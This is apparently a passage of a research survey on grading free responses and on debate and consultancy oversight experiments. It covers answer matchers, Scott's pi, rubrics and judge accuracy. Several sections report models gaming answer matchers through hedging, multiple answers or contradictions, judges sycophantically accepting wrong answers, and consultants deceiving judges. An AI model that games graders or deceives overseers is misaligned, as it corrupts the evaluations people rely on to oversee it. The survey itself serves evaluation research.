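The drop in scores when researchers remove the options is only as trustworthy as the grading of the free responses, because a grader that is too strict exaggerates the drop and one that is too lenient hides it. Graders range from short scripts that compare characters to large models that judge a response without a reference answer.

### Grading by rule

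Exact match accepts a response only if it matches the reference answer character for character. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which "f(x)=2x" fails because the reference, "f(x) = 2 x", contains extra spaces. On the nitrogen problem, exact match would reject "0 J/K" because the reference is a bare 0. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested the method on short factual questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that human annotators considered correct and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any response that contains the reference reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers. On the nitrogen problem, this looser rule would accept "10 J/K" because it contains a 0.

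A grader can allow a margin of error for numerical answers. Chandak and colleagues told their graders to accept a number if it differed from the reference by less than 1% of the mean of the two, so 2.88 and 2.89 count as the same answer. A margin like this is wrong for counts. If a question asks how many days there were in 2024, a grader using this margin would accept 365, which is within 0.3% of the right answer, 366.

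The rule also breaks down when the reference is 0. Suppose a chemist gets 2.88 J/K for the gas, rounds the heat to 858 joules, and gets -858/298 = -2.879 J/K for the surroundings. Her total is 0.001 J/K instead of 0 because of rounding. But the mean of 0.001 and 0 is 0.0005, so her relative error is 200%, as it would be for any other positive number. The grader needs a second rule for such cases, such as counting any answer within 0.01 J/K of zero as zero.

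Programs such as Math-Verify check whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics sets. More than 99% of the responses the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct responses. Such checkers can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that Math-Verify also has trouble with answers made up of several separate ranges.

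The checkers recognised only 78% of right answers on the hardest of the four sets, and less than 60% on general science questions. They also recognised a smaller share when stronger models wrote the responses, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. A rule-based grader may therefore understate the performance gap between strong and weak models, which oversight experiments rely on.

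### Matching by a model

In answer matching, a model compares the response with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues told their models to accept a response only if it had at least as much information as the reference. The response "Labrador" therefore matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse.

Models that grade free responses can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grading answers to Korean legal questions agreed with people 88% of the time. It passed some generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, and failed some that were more specific than a brief reference answer. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

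Combining rules with a model works better than using either alone. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compared graders on four collections of responses already labelled right or wrong. On average, exact match agreed with the labels 57% of the time and Math-Verify 66%. CompassVerifier, a model trained for grading, reached 89%, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 91% with ordinary instructions. The paper's own system reached 93%. It first applies narrow rules learned from earlier grading errors, then uses GPT-5.4 Mini if no rule fits. One rule accepts 6.79 for a torque of 6.79 Nm, provided the question specifies newton metres.

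Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to doubtful labels or ambiguous questions. For example, whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π depends on whether the question asks for an exact value or an approximation. A better grader can't settle that unless the question writer specifies "an exact value" or "two decimal places".

### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

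A grader, like a judge, can get a high percentage of verdicts right by accepting everything. Chandak and colleagues therefore report Scott's pi, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = a² + (1 − a)²

Pₒ is the share of responses on which the grader agrees with the true verdicts. The value a is the average of the share of responses the grader marks right and the share that are actually right. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

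Suppose 60 of 100 responses are right, and a grader accepts 55 of these along with 15 of the 40 wrong ones. It correctly accepts 55 responses and correctly rejects 25, so Pₒ is 0.80. It marks 70% of the responses right, and 60% are actually right, so a is the average, 0.65, and Pₑ is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. Pi is then 0.255/0.455, or 0.56.

If 70% of responses are right, a grader that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time but has a pi of −0.18. Its Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, would be 0. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each side's own rate of marking responses right, so it doesn't penalise a grader for being too lenient overall.

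### The grading study by Chandak and colleagues

Chandak and colleagues compared graders on three question sets. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they used responses by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest level, and Math-Verify supplied the verdicts treated as correct. Answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are often in ordinary language, which rules cannot check, so two of the researchers independently graded 800 MMLU-Pro responses and 792 GPQA Diamond responses from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3. They used web search and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question with its four responses. The final comparison excludes questions that depend on their answer options.

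The table shows the results on MATH. The last column is an estimate based on pi and on Qwen2.5-7B's free-response accuracy of about 52%.

| Source of the verdict | Scott's pi | Verdicts per 100 that differ from Math-Verify's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the response with the reference | 0.97 | 1 or 2 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the response without the reference | 0.72 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B assesses each option separately | 0.43 | 28 |
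| Qwen2.5-7B picks from a list of options | 0.26 | 34 |

The two multiple-choice figures show how well success with the options predicts success without them, not how often grading is mistaken. When Qwen2.5-7B picked from a list, 85% of the questions on which its multiple-choice and free-response results differed were ones it passed only in multiple choice. When it assessed each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, very close to its free-response score, but the results still differed on more than a quarter of the questions. Some of these differences would probably appear even between two rounds of free response.

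Math-Verify is a rule-based checker and may have rejected some correct answers. But it rarely disagreed with the matcher, so it can't have rejected many unless the matcher rejected the same ones.

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Running 17 models on both sets cost no more with a matcher than with multiple choice, where responses were longer. On Suzgun and colleagues' news questions, three models used as graders gave the same verdict on 94.7% of 850 free responses.

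Agreement between graders, whether human or AI, doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a mistake. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some questions need a specialist, and that individual human verdicts may be wrong. A grader who doesn't know chemistry might not realise that "propan-2-one" and "acetone" are the same substance. They could easily look up the name, but would find it harder to tell whether two descriptions of a reaction mechanism are equivalent.

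The results also don't extend to long answers that require judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the human examiners'.

### Why judges without a reference accept too much

DeepSeek v3 had a pi of 0.98 on MATH when it could see the reference and 0.72 when it could not. Without the reference, the model has to verify the answer, which is often as hard as solving the problem. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond without a reference, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting a wrong response. Chandak and colleagues observe that such judges often decide a response is right from a superficial reading. They also suggest a link with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user presents.

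Shared mistakes probably contribute too. A judge that reworks the nitrogen problem but leaves out the surroundings will get 2.88 J/K and accept Gemma's 2.89. It would also reject the correct answer, 0, but it will seldom see that answer if the question is hard enough to mislead most of the models that answered it.

The tendency to err by accepting wrong answers is stronger in some models than in others. In *SLMJury* (2026), false acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on judging mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 79% and rejected 73%. If half the proofs were valid, false acceptances would make up about 95% of Claude's errors and 56% of GPT-5.5's.

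### Graders that override the reference

A model grading against a reference answer may still rely on its own beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade by those. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was an unrelated answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only one or two points. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the grader's existing beliefs.

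Real reference answers are rarely as absurd as an unrelated answer, but expert question sets contain many correct answers that models would judge wrong. A grading model that calculates 2.88 J/K for the nitrogen question might reject a response of 0 even when given the reference answer. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's verdicts and take more of that sample from questions that the grading model itself gets wrong.

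### Responses written to get past the grader

A response that is vague or offers several answers might match the reference without committing to anything. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told two models to answer in ways that might fool a matcher. The models wrote at length, gave several answers when unsure, or stated a right answer and then contradicted it. Four fairly small matchers graded the responses. The average score fell in most cases, and yes-or-no verdicts were harder to manipulate than scores between 0 and 1. The smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B, was far too lenient and passed every response in some groups.

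Hedging may help on some questions even though it lowers the average score, because a model told to be vague also spoils answers it would have got right. With yes-or-no grading on GPQA Diamond, the hedged response passed where the plain one failed on up to 9% of questions, and on 1% to 4% with GPT-4.1 mini as the matcher. A model that hedged only when its plain answer was wrong could keep those gains, though some of them may come simply from answering a second time. The obvious defence is to require one final answer and grade only that. A response of "0 or 2.88 J/K" should then fail because it gives two answers.

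Khatore and colleagues used fixed instructions and didn't search for the responses that worked best. Training a model against a grader is effectively such a search. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that even leading models, given the reference answer, sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, though retraining a grader can almost eliminate this. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker graders may accept very long wrong answers.

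A grader's accuracy on ordinary responses does not show how well it resists manipulation. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to grade and tested it on responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted. Training raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, but responses that opened with a misleading claim to be correct also fooled it more often, 35% of the time instead of 22%. Chandak and colleagues, who did not test manipulation, recommend also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only when a matcher grades it.

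### Right answers that the reference leaves out

A matcher that follows its instructions will reject a correct answer that is missing from the reference. Feng and colleagues used 624 answers to develop their grader. Yes-or-no matching wrongly passed 5 of them and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the list of reference answers was incomplete.

Their grader accepts a response that matches the reference answer and checks any other response against evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the response can't influence what it finds. On new answers, right answers lost 8% of their credit, down from 20% with yes-or-no matching, but the credit given to wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. The method suits trivia, which Wikipedia covers well, but it would probably help less with GPQA's questions, which are hard to answer by searching. For expert questions, it makes more sense for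 the question writer to list every acceptable answer in advance.

### How grading errors affect the judge's score

In an oversight experiment, the grader has the reference answer and the judge under test does not. On MATH, DeepSeek v3 made about one grading mistake per 100 responses with the reference answer and 14 without it. Near-perfect grading of a question set therefore does not show that a judge will find the questions easy.

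The grader's mistakes also lower the judge's score. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader marks 14 of the right ones wrong, as the rule-based checkers did on average. A judge who makes no mistakes will score 93%. A cautious judge who accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is correct on 160 answers, or 80%, and so is a trusting judge who accepts 90 and 30. But if the 14 misgraded answers are typical of the right ones, the cautious judge will score 77% and the trusting judge 74%. An experimenter could easily conclude that the protocol that made the first judge more cautious also made that judge more accurate.

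Feng and colleagues found a bias of this kind when they compared ways of estimating how likely a model's answers were to be right. Grading by exact match favoured methods that did worse under human grading, because those methods gave low confidence to right answers that exact match had marked wrong. On fresh questions the difference was smaller and may have been due to chance.

An expert can limit the problem by regrading every answer on which the judge and the grader disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because regrading only the disagreements could raise the judge's score but never lower it.

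## Which subjects survive the demand for an exact answer

A matching model can grade answers reliably only if the question has a single short answer. Many expert questions don't, and such questions are far more common in some subjects than in others. Requiring exact answers therefore changes which subjects the experiment covers.

### Specific and unique questions

An exact-answer question must be specific, meaning that the stem alone makes clear what kind of answer to give and in how much detail. It must also have a unique answer, apart from different ways of writing it. The hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam meets both conditions because it names the bone, specifies what to count and requires a number.

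*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* gives an example of a law question that isn't specific. The stem asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment. More than one option begins "State law, because", and these options differ only in the reason. Someone who sees only the stem can't know that the reason counts, and may write only "state law".

The graph question in Humanity's Last Exam has a single right answer only because it comes with a list of options. It concerns a random process that starts on one line of a graph, keeps one end of the line fixed, and moves the other end to a random neighbour. A class of graphs is "well-behaved" if the process always ends up equally likely to be in any of its possible states. Of the five classes listed, only the connected non-bipartite graphs qualify. (A graph is connected if it is all in one piece,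 and bipartite if its points split into two groups with lines only between the groups.) Without the list, any narrower class would also be right, such as the class that contains only the triangle.

A mathematician could repair this question by asking which connected graphs make the process settle in this way. The only answer is "the non-bipartite ones". But this wording gives away part of the solution. One of the original distractors, the class of all non-bipartite regular graphs, is wrong only because such a graph may be disconnected. It caught people who forgot to check for this, and the new wording makes that check unnecessary.

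The law question is harder to fix. If the writer accepts "state law" as the whole answer, a random guess is right half the time and the legal reasoning no longer matters. If she also asks for the reason, a grader has to decide whether a reason argued differently amounts to the same one, so the answer is no longer exact.

### What is left after conversion

Chandak and colleagues applied both conditions to existing multiple-choice sets. Two of the researchers rated every GPQA Diamond question from 1 to 5 for specificity and uniqueness. They discussed the questions on which they disagreed, then kept only those questions in the set that both rated at least 4 on each scale.

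MMLU-Pro was too large to rate entirely by hand, so the researchers first had DeepSeek V3 score each question stem from 1 to 10 for how answerable it was without the options. They kept stems that scored 8 or more. These came disproportionately from engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry, where answers are often numbers, so the researchers drew a sample of 800 balanced across subjects and rated those by hand.

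| Starting questions | Number | Kept | Share kept | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 126 | 64% | Two human raters |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | About 5,500 | 46% | A model scored each stem |
| Balanced sample of those 5,500 | 800 | 493 | 62% | Two human raters |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 7,130 | 59% | Text search and punctuation |

Multiplying the two MMLU-Pro shares suggests that about 28% of the set would survive both steps. That is probably a little low, because law, psychology and history lost the most questions, and the balanced sample had relatively more law and history than the 5,500 questions it came from. Even GPQA Diamond, which contains only biology, physics and chemistry, lost more than a third of its questions.

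The last row of the table comes from *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, where Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown used a cruder filter. They deleted questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", as well as stems that didn't end in a full stop or a question mark. This filter removes some questions that are easy to convert, such as "Which of the following is the capital of France?", which needs no options. It also keeps some questions with more than one correct answer, because it doesn't check for uniqueness. It would keep the question about which components bacterial cells lack, although a biologist could answer it with many different lists.

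Raman and his co-authors acknowledge both kinds of error. They also report that a similar filter, applied to MMLU, did not systematically remove subjects that depend on reasoning rather than recall. This is consistent with the losses that Chandak and colleagues found in law and history, because the number of defensible answers depends on the subject, while the use of a phrase such as "which of the following" reflects a writer's habits and need not vary much by subject. The stricter check is worth its drawbacks in an oversight experiment because it protects judges from losing marks when they are right.

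A different kind of test also suggests that some subjects depend on their options more than others. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that when "none of the above" was among the options, models' accuracy on MMLU fell by 66% in business ethics and 61% in questions on human ageing, but by only 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics. The paper's explanation is that a model can work out a mathematical answer first and then look for it, while an ethics question requires it to compare the merits of the options. That is plausible, but the ethics questions may also have become unfair. If the best of four imperfect policies is removed, the second best may be a reasonable choice, so "none of the above" is not clearly right.

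### Questions written to have exact answers

Writers who know from the start that they need an exact answer can avoid some of these losses. SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, and BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, called for questions with "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time" (quoted by Chandak and colleagues). Almost any subject can supply such questions. In law, a writer could ask for the year of a judgment or the name of the judge, but not whether the judgment was sound.

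Humanity's Last Exam has more elaborate rules. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to give a 0 to any question that asks for a proof, an explanation or a theory, or that asks what is ethical. Numerical answers should have at most two or three decimals. Questions about law must include a date, such as "as of 2024", because the law changes. In psychology and philosophy, reviewers usually checked that the contributor's explanation referred to a book, a paper or a standard theory.

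Contributors found ways to get exact answers from unpromising material. One chemistry question asks for the steps of a reaction in a fixed notation, so the stem does some of the narrowing that options would otherwise do. A question on Biblical Hebrew asks for every closed syllable in a verse and names four scholars whose research on pronunciation the answer should follow. Without those names, a Hebraist who held another view could defend a different list. Because the question specifies which account to use, it tests whether the answerer can apply that account, not whether she can choose between accounts.

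These rules still allowed multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the set and always have at least five options. An exact-answer question was admitted only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could be admitted even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues explain that closed questions about frontier research are difficult to write, so contributors sometimes used multiple choice to ask for the most plausible of several answers. Reviewers had to be reminded to compare the options instead of looking for a perfect answer.

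In the resulting set, mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions and the humanities and social sciences together for 9%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. The format is probably not the only reason for this imbalance, because the organisers emphasised mathematics and the mix also depends on who chose to contribute. It limits what anyone can learn from the set about oversight in other subjects. A random sample of 200 questions would include about 18 from the humanities and social sciences. If a judge guessed whether each answer to those 18 was right or wrong, her score on them could easily fall anywhere between 27% and 73%.

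### Exact answers that experts still dispute

Experts can disagree about the answer to a question even when the rules require it to have only one. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions, and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count a question as disputed.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as they stood, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many repairs corrected only the notation or the written solution, so the nearly three-quarters of questions that were not accepted did not all have wrong answers. Among the questions that failed the first check, the type of problem varied by subject. In mathematics, 60% of the reference answers were valid and 37% were wrong, so the auditors could nearly always reach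 a verdict. In the humanities and social sciences, fewer than 30% were valid and most of the rest were uncertain.

Part of that difference comes from the auditors' own policy. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle what was correct, and treated other subjects cautiously. But even in physics, about two-thirds of the failed questions ended up uncertain, so the subjectivity of the humanities can't explain all of the uncertainty.

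One of the repairs shows how the right answer can depend on a convention. The question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of proposals the target should accept if the same model is used as both draft and target. The contributor's answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two calculations differently and the results don't quite match. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could defend the original answer. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" to the stem would have made 1 the only right answer, but the question would then no longer have tested whether engineers know when theory and practice differ.

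### Whether the surviving questions still test judgement

People are most likely to need help overseeing a model when no answer key exists. In Cotra's medical example, good advice may depend on weighing a drug's benefits against its side effects for a particular patient. When researchers demand a single indisputable answer, questions like this are the first they exclude.

Questions with exact answers can still require judgement. The nitrogen problem has a one-character answer, but to reach it a chemist must decide what "total" includes, and Gemma got that decision wrong. A judge who hears two models debate the problem has to recognise that a correct calculation can leave out something relevant. A question with an exact answer can therefore test whether a judge notices an omission or a misapplied rule. It is much less suited to testing whether she can weigh valid considerations against each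 other, because experts who agree on every consideration may still weigh them differently.

Part of this loss is unavoidable in any format. If specialists are evenly split on a legal question, nobody can say whether the judge was right, and offering four options doesn't change that. But multiple choice preserves questions on which experts can agree which of the given answers is best without agreeing on the ideal answer. The business ethics questions are probably of this type, as are the "most plausible" questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Such questions suit a debate between two supplied answers, but not an experiment in which the judge sees a single answer and has to call it right or wrong.

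It is hard to predict whether oversight methods will look better or worse on the subjects that survive. In a calculation, a debater can point to one faulty line, and the judge may be able to check it herself. In a legal dispute, a debater can cite authorities whose weight a layperson cannot assess. But legal arguments are mostly in ordinary language, while a judge who can't read a chemical formula may not be able to follow a dispute about chemistry at all. A good or bad result in mathematics and chemistry is therefore weak evidence about how the methods would perform in law.

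### Long answers graded with rubrics

Researchers can also grade long answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, instead of requiring short ones. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,346 tasks that professionals based on their own work. One task is to compare two American defence companies for a credit rating committee. Each task has a rubric, usually of 15 to 40 checkpoints, which a grader marks as true or false. Experts give each checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10, and the score is the weight of the satisfied checkpoints divided by the total weight.

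The rubric format brings back subjects that are often excluded when questions need exact answers. Education has 329 tasks, finance 244 and law 215, which together make up 59% of the set. The humanities and social sciences have only 116, or 9%, the same share as in Humanity's Last Exam, although the categories in the two sets differ. The rubric format also excludes some tasks, because the organisers kept only those with clearly definable criteria for success and dropped those that depended on subjective preference. The credit rating task, for example, requires each company's ratio of orders to sales, which has an exact answer, and then an explanation of what the difference reveals about the companies. The explanation can be graded with a rubric, but an expert first has to turn it into statements that are either true or false.

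A rubric takes more work to prepare than an exact answer, which needs only to be written and checked. A language model drafted each rubric, an expert rewrote it and at least one other expert reviewed it. To calibrate the grading model, experts also marked a sample answer to each task, checkpoint by checkpoint, and gave written reasons, which senior experts then checked. This took so much labour that the organisers did it for only 245 tasks, which required over 4,000 verdicts at an average of 17 checkpoints per task.

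Even with this calibration, the grading model often disagreed with the experts. *Xpertbench* reports that the rate of agreement exceeded the rate of disagreement by 52 percentage points, which means they agreed 76% of the time if there were no ties. Whether 76% is good depends on how often two experts would agree, which may also be well below 100%.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade reports by three AI research systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria that experienced AI researchers had written. The two graders gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. So they agreed least on critical analysis, the part of the answer that exact-answer questions leave out and that the rubric was meant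 to capture.

The choice of grader also affected the comparison between systems. Gemini's research system scored 69% with Sonnet as grader and 81% with Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's scored 62% and 77%. Both changes were larger than the gap between the systems. Gemini's system scored higher with both graders, but its lead was statistically significant only with Sonnet.

Long answers are difficult to grade even in a subject with clear facts. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash grade university students' written answers to chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 criteria. It matched the human verdict 78% of the time, and 81% after seeing five marked examples. Answer matchers did far better on competition mathematics. The subjects and models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the answers.

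In an oversight experiment, such errors would hide much of a method's benefit. Suppose a judge has to say which of two long answers is better, and researchers score her against a grading model that agrees with experts 76% of the time and makes mistakes independently of hers. If she agrees with the experts 60% of the time, her measured score will be 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.24, or 55%. If a better protocol raises her agreement with the experts to 80%, her measured score will be 66%. The measured gain is about 10 points instead of 20, so the researchers would need nearly four times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence.

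If the judge and grader are both language models, they may also overrate the same kind of polished but shallow analysis. The judge's measured score would then be too high, and collecting more tasks wouldn't correct it. Having experts grade the answers avoids this problem, but it requires the labour that researchers saved by using exam questions with stored answers.

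## Debate and consultancy experiments with supplied options

Supplied options give each debater a side to defend and let a program score the judge's choice. But they guarantee that one side is right, which a judge could not count on in ordinary use.

### From four options to two

A debate between two models has room for only one distractor, so researchers who start from a four-option question have to discard the other two, and their choice determines how hard the question is for the judge. If they keep a random distractor, a judge who can rule out one of the original three on her own will be right 67% of the time, as calculated earlier, and a judge who can rule out two will be right 83% of the time. If they keep the distractor that is hardest to dismiss, both judges fall to 50%, provided that it is also the hardest for them. A debate could then add up to 50 points to the second judge's score,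 instead of 17. However, a very convincing distractor is more likely to be a correct answer.

### Early experiments on reading comprehension

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants saw all the options and chatted with an assistant that could recommend any of them. Nobody had to choose a distractor for it to defend, so its wrong answers were its own mistakes. On both MMLU and QuALITY, people with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help.

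The first tests with two assigned sides were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) selected a correct and an incorrect option for each question. People who knew the text wrote a convincing argument for each option, and people who had not read the full text used the arguments to choose between them. The arguments did not make their choices more accurate. Later that year, the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

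Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer exchanges and more skilled debaters, 12 of whom came from New York University's debate team. They used hard QuALITY questions about science fiction stories and kept the distractor that QuALITY's own readers had most often named as the best. The debaters had read the story and could reveal short excerpts from it. The judges had not read it, and in 91% of the debates they initially gave each option a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

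With two options, Michael and colleagues could also score the judge's confidence. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p scored log₂ p, minus 0.05 for each time she prolonged the session. Someone who ended the session at once and answered "50%" would score −1. Judges in the human consultancies averaged −1.24. Their sessions lasted four rounds on average, so removing the penalty would raise this by at most 0.2, to about −1.04. The judges were right three times in four, but their confident mistakes lowered their average so much that they would have scored better by answering "50%" at once. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 5%, for example, scored −4.3 before the penalty. In the human debates, judges averaged −0.89 with the penalty included, slightly better than answering "50%" at once.

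*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY and the best distractor, but with a model, GPT-4 Turbo, as each debater. Each debater wrote 16 drafts of every argument and submitted the one that a model rated most persuasive.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

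People scored 60% from the question and two options alone, 10 points above chance, so the options may have contained clues to the answer. But debate raised accuracy by much more than 10 points. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Optimization helped consultants most when they defended the wrong answer.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the debaters' arguments. The debaters could also quote the hidden story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, showing the judge only the quotations worked better than showing the quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer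 was right.

### When judges see everything the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included MMLU, GPQA and a set of questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters and differed only in ability. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same model also served as a judge, as did three weaker models on the tasks without images.

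For multiple-choice sets, the researchers paired the right answer with a random distractor, but some tasks needed other methods. For a set of school mathematics problems, a model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers paired one that gave the right result with one that did not, so the wrong option was a mistake a model had made. For a set of logic puzzles, they took a correct proof and swapped "is" with "is not", which produced errors a model would be unlikely to make. A judge could spot these errors by checking each step, but the researchers examined 12 mistaken verdicts on these puzzles and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

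Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The comparison with the unaided judge was less favourable:

- With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though judges did better still when they could read the article.
- On the five text tasks without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.
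- On the questions about images, debate made no clear difference.

The benefit may therefore depend on giving the judge information she lacks. Another explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that developers train models to answer questions directly and hardly ever to judge debates. The random distractors in their experiment may also have left little room for improvement. The experiment could also have missed small gains, since the standard error of a score near 50% is 4.4 points on one task of 128 questions and 2 points on five tasks together.

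### Letting the model choose its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied open roles, in which the model defends the answer it would have given anyway. Fabien Roger had proposed open consultancy earlier that year. The researchers had already run every question with the consultant assigned to each answer, so for open consultancy they reused the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. In open debate, one debater defends the model's own answer and the other defends the remaining option. The model's own answer was right for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions about images.

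In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right answer. In open debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 84% of the time, there are 5.25 right choices for every wrong one, so to raise overall accuracy, debate has to gain more than 5.25 percentage points on wrong choices for every point it loses on right ones. This explains why open debate did not beat open consultancy overall, despite exposing many more errors. If the judge's verdicts will be used to train the model, catching errors may be worth some loss of overall accuracy, because approving the model's confident mistakes would reinforce them.

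### Why a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat

In ordinary consultancy, a judge who trusts the consultant completely scores 50%, because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. With Kenton and colleagues' open consultants, the same judge would score 84% on text questions without a hidden article. The 34-point difference comes entirely from the rule for assigning answers, since the judge's skill is the same in both cases.

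Let h be the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer, d her accuracy when it defends the wrong one, and c the share of questions on which it defends the right one. Her overall accuracy is

ch + (1 − c)d

The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer, so d was 60%. If these were half of all sessions, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that h was about 88%. Suppose instead that the consultants had chosen their own answers and, having read the story, were right 90% of the time. The judge's accuracy would then have been 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 85%, slightly higher than the 84% for debate. This estimate may be a little too high, because the questions that mislead a well-informed consultant are probably harder than average. If the judge caught only 40% of the consultants'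 mistakes, accuracy would be 83%, and debate's lead would still shrink from 10 points to about 1.

There is still a good reason for the 50% rule. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which people who can't tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. The rule also gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds. A researcher worried about deceptive models should want to know how the judge copes with a dishonest adviser, but d measures that more directly than an average of h and d. Kenton and colleagues say that beating ordinary consultancy is only weak evidence for debate.

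Debate also has the advantage of showing the judge a case for each answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated this advantage from the effect of rebuttal by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy on QuALITY. In single consultancy, the judge reads a case for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates a case for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the ratings. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant responds to the other.

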